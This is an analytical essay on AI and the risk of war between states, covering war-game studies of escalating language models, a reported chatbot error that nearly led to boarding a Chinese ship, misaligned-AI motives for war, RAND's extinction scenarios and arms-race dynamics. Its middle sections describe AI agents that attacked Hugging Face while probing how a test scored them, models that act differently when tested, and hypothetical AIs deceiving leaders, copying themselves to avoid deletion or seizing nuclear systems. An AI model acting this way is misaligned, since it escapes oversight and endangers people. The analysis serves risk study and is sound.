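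Payne's study had no human players, so we can't tell from it whether people would have done better. In a 2024 experiment, Max Lamparth and colleagues gave the same simulated crisis between the United States and China to language models and to national security experts. As Payne summarises it, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. They were also very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario, and they failed to take proper account of differences between opponents.

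Payne calls the rates of nuclear use in his simulations remarkably high by historical standards. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but the comparison is a little unfair because real leaders have had to live with the consequences of their decisions. Human players can be reckless in games too, as some were in the AI race games. Proud Prophet, a large Pentagon war game in 1983, ended in an all-out nuclear exchange between human players.

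Payne has put his code and results online, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of his games. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tests models on the spread of nuclear weapons and on arms control as well as on escalation. Payne's own earlier study with Baptiste Alloui-Cros gives his results some support. It used the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, though both do better if they cooperate than if they betray each other. Over nearly 32,000 decisions, an earlier generation of Google's models exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this lowered their scores, and Anthropic's adapted to the situation. The companies' models differed in similar ways in the later games, which suggests that the differences are not just due to chance.

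### Would an adviser behave like a player?

A model that plays a ruthless president may still give a real president cautious advice, much as a novelist can write a convincing warmonger without being one. Language models learn from human writing, where leaders may calmly back down less often than they do in real life. Payne's models may have been continuing the kind of story that the simulation resembled.

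The rules also rewarded aggression, because every game had a winner and a nuclear strike could decide which side won. In two games, a model that was about to lose won with a nuclear attack exactly at the deadline. Tong Zhao of Princeton University suggests, in Jacobs' article, that models may not understand "stakes" as humans do. That may be true, but it is hard to tell from games that could be won with a last-minute attack, since a real attacker would expect retaliation within the hour.

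*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a blog post, discusses another problem, the accident rule. Accidents in the game could only make things worse, whereas in a real crisis a missile might fail to launch or an officer might refuse an order. The rule may also explain the unintended escalations that Jacobs reports in 86 per cent of games. Jacobs takes them to mean that the models went further than their own reasoning justified. An average game had about 31 choices, counting both players. If each had a 6 per cent chance of an accident, about 86 per cent of games would include at least one, however carefully the models reasoned.

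Twenty-one games are also too few to measure rare behaviour. Claude never started a full-scale nuclear war in its 14 games, but a model that would start one in an average of one game in ten would still have about a 23 per cent chance of playing 14 games without starting any.

Finally, the result depends on the set-up and may be easy to change. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that simple, non-technical interventions in an earlier war game made the models escalate much less. A defence ministry could presumably do the same. It could also accidentally make a model escalate more, because a staff officer describing a real crisis to it will mention deadlines and threats to the country's survival.

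GPT-5.2's change of behaviour may therefore be the most useful of Payne's findings. A ministry that tested the model only on slow-moving crises might have judged it safe. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios and did not vary them separately, so something else in those scenarios may have caused part of the change. The change is still a good reason to test any AI military adviser under time pressure before trusting it in an emergency.

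The political scientist P. W. Singer argues in AI Frontiers that such experiments have little bearing on real nuclear decisions, because leaders would not blindly follow an AI's advice against their own judgement. Payne and Zhao agree that no country is likely to give an AI direct control of its nuclear weapons soon, but they expect commanders to rely on AI more when they have very little time.

Singer is probably right about a president who knows that an AI is recommending war. But AI can also influence the president's judgement much earlier, through a briefing that doesn't identify the sources of its facts. If the briefing repeated an AI's mistake, the president would be basing his own judgement on that mistake.

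### The false report about a Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026 CNN reported that something like this had happened in the American armed forces that spring, during the war with Iran. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* summarises the events in this order:

1. US Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, supplied information about the manifest (the cargo list) of a Chinese ship in the Middle East.
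2. An analyst used a chatbot to examine this intelligence.
3. The chatbot combined public information with secret signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications and other electronic signals. It wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts linked to a nuclear weapons programme.
4. The analyst used AI again, this time to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report.
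5. The report circulated in the military, and officials treated it as ordinary intelligence.
6. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Armed personnel got ready to board it, and aircraft took off.
7. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials read the report more closely. They discovered that AI had helped to produce it and that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and they stopped the operation.

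This account comes entirely from anonymous sources. Four of them told CNN that the military had moved towards intercepting the ship, and two described the boarding party and the aircraft. Only one source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, adds that we do not know exactly how the analyst used the AI or how anyone noticed the mistake.

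The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. The Times of Israel's *US nearly raided Chinese ship after AI falsely flagged ‘nuclear’ cargo* reports that US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond either. Two weeks after CNN's report, a summary of an opinion article by the AI critics Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender still described the incident as not independently verified.

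Four sources make it likely that the false report existed and that officers acted on it. Their accounts do not show how close the operation came to going ahead, because aircraft can be in the air long before a commander gives the final order. The sources may also have disliked the military's fast adoption of AI and described the incident in the most alarming way.

### How close the incident came to war

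The incident took place in the spring and the operation was a search of one ship, but the headline of that summary was *Error-Prone AI Nearly Sparked World War Three Last Month*. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, Biddle (2026) complains that the technology world ignored the incident because it was too busy with imaginary doomsdays. He has a point about the lack of attention, but "almost started a war" is one person's judgement, and similar incidents in the past suggest that a boarding would probably not have led to war.

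In 1993 American officials wrongly believed that a Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed it until China agreed to an inspection in Saudi Arabia, and the inspectors found none. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The US government blamed outdated maps, an explanation China did not accept. In 2001 an American spy plane collided with a Chinese fighter and the Chinese pilot died. China protested angrily each time and held the spy plane's crew for 11 days, but it did not retaliate with force.

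The 2026 case could have been more dangerous than the one in the 1990s. China's armed forces were much stronger, a war was already going on nearby, and a boarding by armed troops is riskier than an inspection both governments have agreed to. If sailors had died and the reported cargo had then turned out not to be on board, China's leaders would have been under great pressure at home to respond.

Suppose, for illustration, that a boarding has a one in four chance of killing somebody, that China then has a one in ten chance of responding with force, and that the fighting has a one in five chance of growing into a war. The chance that a boarding leads to war is then one in 200. If similar mistakes caused one such boarding every year for 20 years, the chance of at least one war would be almost 10 per cent. If one in ten of those wars became nuclear, the chance of a nuclear war would be about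 1 per cent. So even if the anonymous source exaggerated, an armed force that regularly made this kind of mistake would be taking a serious risk.

### Why the check came so late

Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that today's AI could help cause a nuclear war by amplifying weaknesses in human judgement, speeding up escalation and flooding leaders with information. Slovic is a psychologist, and Lin wrote the question about the president's screens.

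Concern about human judgement in nuclear decisions predates chatbots. Slovic and Lin (2020) describe human thinking as dominated by fast, intuitive reactions, which work well in everyday life but may be the worst way to decide about nuclear weapons. They were worried at the time about social media, which spreads information faster and further. Quist, in *The Effects of Psychological Biases and Social Media on Nuclear War Decisions*, lists two of the biases they discuss. One is psychic numbing, in which people's concern fails to keep up with the number of lives at stake, so that 100,000 deaths may feel little worse than 10,000. The other is the prominence effect, in which people tend to favour whichever goal is easiest to defend.

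The prominence effect may help to explain the ship incident. An officer can easily defend stopping a shipment of nuclear parts, whereas a small chance of war with China is harder to picture and easier to leave to somebody else. A clear report that names the cargo makes the need to stop it even more prominent. This is speculation, since nobody has published the reasoning of the people involved, but commanders in almost any crisis would face the same temptation.

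"AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster," another source told CNN. Before chatbots, an analyst might have needed days to search public records and compare them with intercepted messages, and would have had more chances to notice that the evidence was weak.

Commanders could receive more false intelligence reports even if AI makes each report more likely to be right, because AI can also greatly increase the number of reports. For example, an intelligence office might write 1,000 reports a year, 2 per cent of them seriously wrong. If its reviewers catch nine errors out of ten, two bad reports a year get through. With AI, the office might write 10,000 reports a year, only 1 per cent of them seriously wrong, but the same reviewers would have a tenth of the time for each. If they caught only half the errors, 50 bad reports would get through, 25 times as many as before, even though AI had halved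 the error rate.

The war with Iran may have provided a much deadlier example. On its first day, American forces bombed an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating writes that old data was the likely cause, and that the school was one of 1,000 targets hit that day with the help of Palantir's AI system Maven. Investigators and journalists are still asking what part Maven played. The retired general John Shanahan, quoted in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

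People also trust confident writing. *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants, who could decline to answer difficult questions chosen because the AI's advice on them was wrong. Participants who had the advice almost never declined, even when it appeared on the screen without their asking. They were right about a third as often as participants without AI, yet nearly twice as confident.

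When the researchers paid for accuracy and penalised mistakes, people followed the AI less and did better. They still admitted ignorance much less often than people who had no AI. An intelligence analyst has more training and more to lose than a volunteer in an experiment, so the effect in an armed force may be smaller. The experiments also leave out the benefit of good advice. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Wharton School paper in which AI made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Users therefore have good reason to stop checking a tool that is right most of the time.

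It also matters whether people see the AI's answer before forming their own. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, studies civil nuclear regulation, where officials may soon use AI to review safety documents. He warns that if reviewers routinely see the AI's answer first, their reviewing gradually changes in ways they find hard to notice. They may also assume that nothing is wrong when the software flags no problem, though this only means the software did not detect one.

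In the ship incident, the second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. An analyst can see that an answer on screen came from a chatbot, but once that answer had the layout and language of a standard intelligence report, readers could not easily tell that nobody had established what was in the hold. The secret material probably made the report more convincing, since few readers could look at the intercepts themselves.

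Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a war-gaming centre at Stanford, said there have always been bad intelligence officers who left out the uncertainty in their sources. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident and much harder to see where the data came from. Officials familiar with the military's systems told CNN that there was no single standard for checking what AI produces. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has ordered the armed forces to adopt AI faster.

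The mistake might have come to light earlier if a rule had required the report to say on its first page that AI helped write it, and to include the original manifest. Such a rule would take little effort to follow and would not require any progress in AI. Officers might come to ignore the label if most reports carried it, but they could still read the manifest before boarding another nuclear power's ship.

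Human checking worked in the end because somebody had time to reread the report before the boarding began. A president who received an equally convincing report of a missile attack might have only ten minutes to decide how to respond. The president might also have less reason for doubt than Petrov, who knew that his warning came from a machine he distrusted.

### Error and misalignment

As far as anyone can tell, the chatbot was inaccurate rather than misaligned. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that it was trying to start a war or working for anyone except the analyst. A more accurate AI would have prevented the incident, but a perfectly loyal one with the same wrong belief about the cargo would have given the same answer.

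The line between ordinary error and misalignment is not perfectly sharp. Marcoccia and colleagues note that language models are notorious for seldom expressing uncertainty. If training rewards confident answers and the user wants honest ones, the model has learned something slightly different from what anyone intended, which could be called a mild form of misalignment. But a test for hidden goals would probably have found nothing in this chatbot, whereas checking its answer against the ship's papers might have revealed the problem in minutes.

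Accidental errors are also less likely than sabotage to start a war. A chatbot that errs by accident will sometimes mistake a cargo of weapons for furniture, or misread a document that nobody was going to act on, so most of its mistakes will not threaten peace. An AI trying to start a war could choose the false report most likely to cause one and time it for the worst day of a crisis. Testing a military's AI for ordinary accuracy does not test for this kind of sabotage.

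AI could also reduce errors. In 1999 the United States mistakenly bombed an embassy without AI being involved, and software that compared target lists with current maps might have prevented it. It is impossible to say whether AI has so far caused more such mistakes than it has prevented, because armed forces do not publish how often their intelligence is wrong. According to Keating, Palantir changed Maven after the Minab strike so that it would re-examine its underlying intelligence before recommending a target. That may catch old data, but Maven could also repeat its original mistake when it checks its own work.

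## Misaligned AI and conflict between states: how each can cause the other

The chatbot that misread a ship's cargo brought two countries closer to war by accident. A misaligned AI might start a war on purpose if that would help it reach its goals, or might cause one while pursuing something unrelated. Conflict between states can also produce misaligned AI, because governments afraid of losing a race may rush to build systems they can't control.

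### Would a misaligned AI want a nuclear war?

A misaligned AI could be dangerous without hating people. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's comparison with an engineer who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam. Power, resources and protection from being switched off would help an AI achieve almost any goal, which raises the question of whether a nuclear war would help it get them.

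A war between states might help a misaligned AI by killing or scattering the people best able to stop it, such as political leaders, soldiers and the engineers who know how it works. The war could also destroy competing AIs in other countries, and people who survived would be too busy finding food to organise much resistance.

But a nuclear war would also destroy most of what the AI runs on. Data centres need electricity, cooling and replacement chips, and the chips come from a few factories that depend on suppliers around the world. An AI that relied on human technicians would probably not survive long without them.

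This objection would weaken if robots could run power stations and chip factories. But by then the AI might be powerful enough to get its way without a war. The most dangerous period would probably come earlier, when an AI could keep a few protected data centres running but could not yet defeat humanity by less destructive means.

Whether an AI would start a nuclear war also depends on its alternatives. Suppose it has a 60 per cent chance of achieving its goals if it waits, and a 10 per cent chance after a nuclear war. It has no reason to start one. If it then learns that its developers will delete it next week, and its chance from waiting falls to 2 per cent, war becomes better than waiting. But it would probably try something less risky first, such as copying itself to other computers.

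A misaligned AI might benefit more from a long cold war than from a nuclear war. Frightened governments would build more data centres, give AI more military work and hesitate to switch it off in case they fell behind. Lukas Gloor, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, suggests that an AI could send copies of its code to foreign governments that have little to lose, and promise to help them dominate the world. If a government accepted, its rivals would have good reason to be alarmed and might attack it, so the AI could cause a war it would have preferred to avoid.

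This is all speculation about systems that do not exist yet, and there is no public evidence that any AI has tried to start a real war. The argument about data centres also assumes that the AI cares about the distant future. An AI that wanted only a high score on today's test would not mind losing its electricity next year, but it would also have little reason to plan a war.

### What RAND found about extinction

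*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by three RAND researchers, examines how an AI might use nuclear weapons. The researchers tried to disprove their own hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively a threat to human survival. They considered only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) lists the three routes to nuclear use that they considered:

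- A government deliberately gives AI a part in nuclear decisions.
- An AI deceives the people who make those decisions, either with propaganda about the enemy or with false technical data.
- An AI takes control of nuclear systems through computer networks, at a time when safeguards have become weak.

The second route seems the easiest because the AI would only have to mislead people who already had the authority to use missiles, rather than break into the systems that launch them.

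None of the three routes led to extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, explains why in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* Even if an AI fired all the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, people live in too many places for it to hit them all. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs did, and the warheads are too few to contaminate all the farmland.

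The researchers were less confident about two other methods. They thought a combination of engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everybody, though the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. A single pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. A few hundred million tonnes of certain powerful greenhouse gases could also make the planet too hot to live on. Nuclear weapons might help to kill the survivors of a pathogen by destroying the places where they had gathered.

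To cause extinction by any method, an AI would need four things:

1. The goal of causing human extinction.
2. Control over the physical systems involved, such as missiles or chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade people to help it, and to hide what it was doing.
4. The ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

The fourth requirement is also the best reason for a misaligned AI to avoid nuclear war. But Vermeer's team counted only extinction, not a "simple global catastrophe", so a war that killed five billion people would have counted as a failure by the AI. An AI that wanted only to end organised resistance could stop well before extinction. A nuclear war also would not need to meet the first requirement, because it could happen without being deliberate, unlike extinction in these scenarios.

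### Wars for a state and wars for the AI itself

In some wars it might be hard to tell whether a government or its AI had chosen to fight. Carayannis and Draper (2022), in *Optimising peace through a Universal Global Peace Treaty*, distinguish warfare enabled by artificial superintelligence (ASI), in which a state uses an ASI to seek global domination, from ASI-directed warfare, in which the ASI seeks domination for itself.

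A president might order an AI to disable a rival's navy, or the AI might do so on its own initiative to stop the rival from building a competing AI. The rival's admirals would see the same attack in both cases and would probably retaliate against the president's country. But the war would be much harder to end if the AI had started it, because the president might offer a ceasefire and be unable to make the AI observe it.

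Carayannis and Draper think that the first kind of war can lead to the second. Suppose engineers build a superintelligence to benefit everybody, and politicians then make them rewrite its goals to favour one country. The AI learns to use weapons and to value defeating rivals. The hasty changes may also leave it with contradictory goals and a reason to distrust the people who keep changing them. After winning the world for its owners, it might turn on them. It could use nuclear weapons in the process, perhaps by taking over an automatic retaliation system such as Dead Hand.

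Their argument draws on work by Alexey Turchin and David Denkenberger, who claim that any AI with sufficiently broad goals will also aim to defeat its actual and possible rivals. Carayannis and Draper conclude that a superintelligence would almost inevitably become independent, whatever controls its builders used. The evidence does not support so strong a conclusion. In a 2023 review that Rendall and colleagues cite, Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none.

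The story about an AI torn between two sets of programmers is especially speculative. A simpler reason to worry about military superintelligence is that an AI that already runs a country's weapons has fewer obstacles if it turns out to be misaligned.

Carayannis and Draper propose a treaty in which states would promise not to go to war with each other. It would take effect once 40 states had ratified it. They hope a superintelligence might respect the treaty too. But states often keep treaties partly because they care about their reputation and want to belong to a respectable group, and an AI may care about neither. The treaty seems more likely to help by giving governments less reason to build a military superintelligence.

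### Why humans and an AI might fail to make a deal

If a misaligned AI and its makers both stood to lose from a fight, they might do better to negotiate. The AI could agree to leave people in charge in exchange for some computing power and a promise that nobody would delete it. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies Fearon's bargaining theory of war to an AI with broadly human abilities and argues that the usual obstacles to a bargain would be especially large.

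Private information could lead to conflict between an AI and humans. Researchers struggle to measure what an AI can do, and they cannot reliably read its goals from its internal workings. An AI and a human might also draw different conclusions from the same facts. Either side could therefore overestimate its chances of winning, as Russia did before its 1904 war with Japan.

The commitment problem could be worse still, because an AI might become much more capable within months, after a single round of training, and people would have no way to hold it to a promise it had made when it was weaker. The AI might have just as little reason to trust human promises, since a new manager or government could decide to delete it. Goldstein adds that humans and AIs would lack focal points, meaning obvious places to stop that both sides recognize by convention. Armies, for example, often halt at a river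 or an old border because each side expects the other to halt there.

Even if both sides would rather cooperate, Rendall and colleagues warn, each might have a reason to strike first. People would fear that the AI was about to become too strong to switch off, and the AI would expect them to try before that happened. (A true superintelligence might be able to win without bargaining at all, so this argument matters most for the period before one exists.)

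A fight between a government and its own AI could easily alarm other states. The government might shut down communications, move its leaders into bunkers, cut power to whole regions or bomb one of its own data centres. A rival watching by satellite would see many of the signs it expects before a war. The government might not want to admit that it had lost control of its most powerful technology, and if it did, the rival might not believe it.

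### Intrusions that look like attacks

An AI could also provoke a foreign government without any interest in war or in that government. In 2026 OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) reached a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI agents also probed US government websites, and in September the Associated Press reported that the company had since paused training its latest models.

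Nobody responded to either incident with force, which is unsurprising because Australia is an ally of the United States, and the American government was dealing with an American company.

The attack on Hugging Face that July better shows how such an incident can develop. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. They seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test they were taking would score them. Hugging Face was an obstacle to this rather than a target in its own right.

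Finding out who was responsible also took time. The agents attacked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July, nine days after the attack began, that its own agents had probably carried it out. Until then, the company did not know its agents were involved and was not hiding a secret operation.

Now suppose that American agents get into a Chinese military network during a crisis over Taiwan. Chinese analysts discover hundreds of programs working together from American servers, and they have to tell their leaders what this means. Several things would be different from the incidents of 2026:

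- **The explanation would come from an enemy.** Washington would say that a private company's AI had done it by accident. An American government that was planning an attack would say the same.
- **The company might seem to be part of the state.** Chinese military writers made that assumption about the laboratory behind AlphaGo, which only played a board game.
- **There would be less time.** Nine days is quick for a technical investigation, but a government that suspects an attack on its nuclear forces may want to respond within hours or minutes.
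- **The network could matter far more than a health portal.** An intrusion into early-warning or command systems is what a state would expect to see before a first strike.

A crisis would also make it harder to believe that an intrusion was accidental, just as it makes a false missile alarm more convincing. If deliberate American intrusions were 20 times as common as accidental ones during a crisis, analysts who assumed that a new one was deliberate would be right about 95 per cent of the time, but they would wrongly blame Washington whenever the intrusion was a real accident.

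A government could also exploit this confusion. After a few genuine accidents, it could attack a rival's network and blame a runaway AI. The rival would know this, so it would be less likely to believe an honest explanation of the next accident. A misaligned AI that wanted a war could disguise its own intrusion as a state's. Rendall and colleagues mention deception by third parties as one way AI could lead states to misjudge each other.

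They also raise the possibility that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that a secret cyberattack had already weakened it. Both sides would then expect to do well in a war. They are discussing attacks by states, but an AI that had damaged a state's systems while pursuing a task of its own could have the same effect.

An accidental intrusion by an AI agent would probably start a war only if it happened during an existing crisis and hit a very sensitive target, and no such case is on record. The great powers break into each other's networks all the time and have not gone to war over it. A leader who discovered an intrusion could cut off the affected computers, raise the alert level or telephone the other side before doing anything irreversible. But as companies run more agents for longer, they will cause more accidents, and they can't control whether one happens during a crisis.

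### How a race could lead to loss of control

Rivalry between states could also lead to the creation of a misaligned AI. Building a powerful AI is faster and easier than building one that is also safe, so anyone who wants above all to be first has a reason to neglect safety. President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and a government that believes this will find delays hard to accept.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing leaves less time for safety research. If a race doubles the speed of AI development, safety researchers have half as long to study each generation of models, or to use it in their work, before a more capable one replaces it. For example, if they need eight months with each generation to learn how to control the next, they have enough time when a new one arrives once a year. If one arrives every six months, they finish only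 three quarters of the work, and the models keep getting more dangerous.

A race would also make much of the existing safety work less useful. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a framework from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which developers are in danger whenever they have built an AI more capable than they can handle safely. Many safety researchers try to detect when this happens by testing models for dangerous abilities or hidden goals. These tests do little good if the race keeps developers from stopping when a model fails. Testing is also harder because current models can often distinguish tests from ordinary use, and sometimes behave differently as a result.

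Rendall and colleagues add that a race encourages secrecy, which keeps the public from debating the risks and makes it harder for American and Chinese researchers to collaborate on safety. A race also gives more influence to whoever is least careful. They cite a 2020 survey that found 72 projects on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed concerns about safety. Even careful developers will sometimes make mistakes. If ten of them each have a 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, and their errors are independent, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will release it.

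People who think that superintelligence would decide the balance of power have a particular reason to worry about losing control of it. Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat its owner if the owner lost control. They think an AI would give its owner such an advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, which is also when it would be hardest to control.

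Advocates of racing think a rational government would race because it faces a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent this view with the payoffs in the middle column below. The right-hand column adds an invented risk of losing control, which is 10 per cent if one state races and 20 per cent if both do. Losing control lowers everyone's payoff by 10, including that of a state that did not race.

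| What the two states do | Payoffs if control is certain | Payoffs with a risk of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 2.6 for the racer, −1 for the other |
| Both race | 2 each | −0.4 each |

In the middle column, a state should race whatever its rival does, because 4 is more than 3 and 2 is more than 0. In the right-hand column, it should hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, because 3 is more than 2.6, and race only if it expects its rival to race, because −0.4 is better than −1. Katzke and Futerman call this second case a trust dilemma, because both states would prefer mutual restraint but each needs to believe that the other will keep to it.

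If the danger of a two-sided race rose above 25 per cent, a state would do better to drop out even if its rival continued. This result depends on the invented assumptions that one racer is safer than two and that losing control is much worse than losing to a rival. A leader who considered foreign domination as bad as extinction would keep racing at far higher risks. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and warns that it might lead officials to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI.

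Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cut the payoff when both sides race from 2 to 1 to account for the risks. That change alone leaves racing as the better choice, since 1 is still more than 0. Their case therefore depends heavily on a further claim, that a state can influence whether its rival races. If it can, a government that starts racing may provoke its rival into racing too.

### Could a lead make the winner more careful?

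Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew the opposite conclusion from the danger of misalignment. He argued in 2024 that the United States should race hard because a large lead would give it time to be careful. A country two years ahead could spend six months on alignment at the critical moment and still win, which would be impossible with a lead of only two weeks.

The best argument for racing is that a careful state could reduce the overall risk of losing control of superintelligence by building it before a reckless rival does. Suppose the careful state would have a 10 per cent chance of losing control, and the rival a 40 per cent chance. If each is equally likely to get there first, the overall risk is 25 per cent. Suppose racing raises the careful state's chance of getting there first to 80 per cent, but the pressure also raises its risk of losing control to 15 per cent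 and the rival's to 50. The overall risk then falls to 22 per cent. If the careful state's own risk rises to 20 per cent instead, the overall risk is 26 per cent, slightly higher than without racing. Nobody knows the real numbers, and small differences in them can determine whether racing raises or lowers the risk.

The argument also depends on the lead lasting. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that it would, because a well-equipped state can steal a rival's models. They put AI companies in 2025 at level two or three on a common five-level security scale, where the top level would stop the most determined state. Catching up may also be easier than staying ahead, since a follower can learn from the leader's models. A leader that could not tell how close its rival was might be afraid to slow down even if it had plenty of time.

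Rendall and colleagues doubt that the winner would use its lead for safety. They write that the Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about alignment, and that in early 2025 its cost-cutters targeted for dismissal most of the federal employees working on AI. They also think that Aschenbrenner assumes too readily that China would let the United States reach superintelligence without going to war.

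OpenAI's pause in September is some evidence on the other side, because a company near the front of the field stopped training its best models when it thought they had become unsafe. But it did so after the agents had caused trouble, and a company can pause far more easily than a government that believes its survival is at stake.

Some supporters of racing argue instead that researchers need advanced models to learn how to align them. Researchers may be unable to tell whether a method that works on a weak model will work on a strong one, and they hope that advanced AI will do much of the research itself. If these supporters are right, slowing AI development would also slow safety research.

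This argument has some merit, but it supports building advanced models more clearly than it supports building them fast. Researchers who need a certain model still benefit from having more time with it. Some of the necessary work is political, and better models do not speed it up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's examples are keeping AGI away from people who would misuse it and reaching an agreement that would stop the loser of a race from starting a preventive war.

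The plan to have AI do alignment research has also had a discouraging start. OpenAI set up a team to build an automated alignment researcher and promised the team 20 per cent of the company's computing power, but disbanded it in 2024, reportedly without having kept the promise. Commercial pressure was probably a bigger cause than competition with China, but a race between governments is unlikely to make such promises easier to keep.

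### Is China racing for superintelligence?

The case for the United States racing is much weaker if China isn't racing. In the table above, a state gets 2.6 if it races alone and 3 if both states hold back.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing. They point out that neither China nor the United States has imposed the secrecy and technology controls that accompanied the nuclear arms race. The United States has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports and now allows Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that thought it was in a race for survival would be unlikely to let its opponent buy such chips.

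Public behaviour is limited evidence, though. A government that was secretly racing would try to look as if it wasn't, and the State Council's targets and the army newspaper's article on AGI allow a more worrying interpretation. China's position could also change quickly. If its leaders come to believe the United States is racing, they may feel they have to race too, even if the Americans started because they wrongly thought China was racing.

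A country can also compete hard in AI without trying to be the first to build superintelligence, and ordinary competition is enough to make developers spend less time on safety. American companies would still be racing each other if China had no AI industry. An agreement between the United States and China could remove one reason for haste, but the companies would also need domestic rules.

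## Promising restraint and widening the group an AI serves

A state that expected to build superintelligence first could try to make its rivals less afraid by promising not to use the AI against them, or by widening the group the AI serves to include them. Making a promise is easier, but the rivals have to believe it.

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could make such a promise credible. They use "restraint" to mean deciding not to threaten other states' survival, even if American AI would make it easy to overpower them. This is a different policy from choosing not to build such an AI, which would also calm a country's rivals.

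### How much reassurance is enough?

Patell and Guest doubt that any promise would fully reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive strategic advantage and certain that Washington wanted to trample it. A real rival would probably be less sure, since it might doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that Washington would use it that way. Restraint only has to bring the rival's overall fear, *q* in the earlier illustrations, below the level at which it would rather fight.

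Suppose Chinese leaders would tolerate up to a 20 per cent chance of being trampled, the threshold from the earlier example. They think there is a 60 per cent chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70 per cent chance that the United States would then get it first, and an 80 per cent chance that it would then trample China. The overall chance of being trampled is about 34 per cent, so they attack. If American promises cut the last figure from 80 to 45 per cent, the overall chance falls to about 19 per cent, and they wait, even though they are still deeply suspicious of the United States.

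The promise may not have to last forever either. A rival that expects to catch up in ten years needs to feel safe only until then.

### Four ways to pay for a promise

A government that planned to trample its rivals would also promise not to, so words alone prove little. Political scientists therefore study costly signals, which cost the sender something. Patell and Guest use a classification by Kai Quek, which depends on when the state pays and whether its later behaviour makes a difference:

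| Type of cost | When the state pays | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, but only if it breaks its promise | A president publicly promises to respect other states' sovereignty, and would lose face by breaking the promise |
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | The government pays for research on making AI systems obey published limits |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | It goes on paying for that research every year |
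| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its promise | It deposits assets with a third party and loses them if it attacks |

Their model shows why sunk and instalment costs work badly here. Suppose a preventive war would cost the United States 20, and that dominating the world would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government but nothing to a restrained one. A restrained government would accept costs of up to 20 to avoid the war. An aggressive one would accept up to 120, because it would avoid the war and then dominate the world. An aggressive government would therefore accept any cost that a restrained one would, so the rival can't learn from the cost which kind of government it faces.

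Tying hands and reducible costs can work because the state is penalized only if it breaks its promise. But the penalty would have to be at least 100, so that even an aggressive government would keep its promise and the rival would not need to know which kind it faced.

### Why the promise may not last

A penalty that large is hard to find because it has to matter to a future United States that is far more powerful than today's. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. If the government deposited a tenth of the country's annual income and AI then made the economy a hundred times larger, the deposit would be worth only a thousandth of annual income. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise by refusing to cooperate in future, but a state that could dominate them might no longer need their cooperation. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to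 China either, especially if they gained from it.

Patell and Guest think reputation would still matter, since a leader might rather be admired than rule as a tyrant. A record of restraint also makes new promises easier to believe. The United States weakened its record in 2026, when its forces seized one foreign leader and supported the killing of another.

They also describe a type shift problem, in which the government that makes the promise may not be the one that has to keep it. Voters may choose a more aggressive president, or power may change the current one's ambitions. When Trump met Xi in November 2026, with about two years left in office, he said they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

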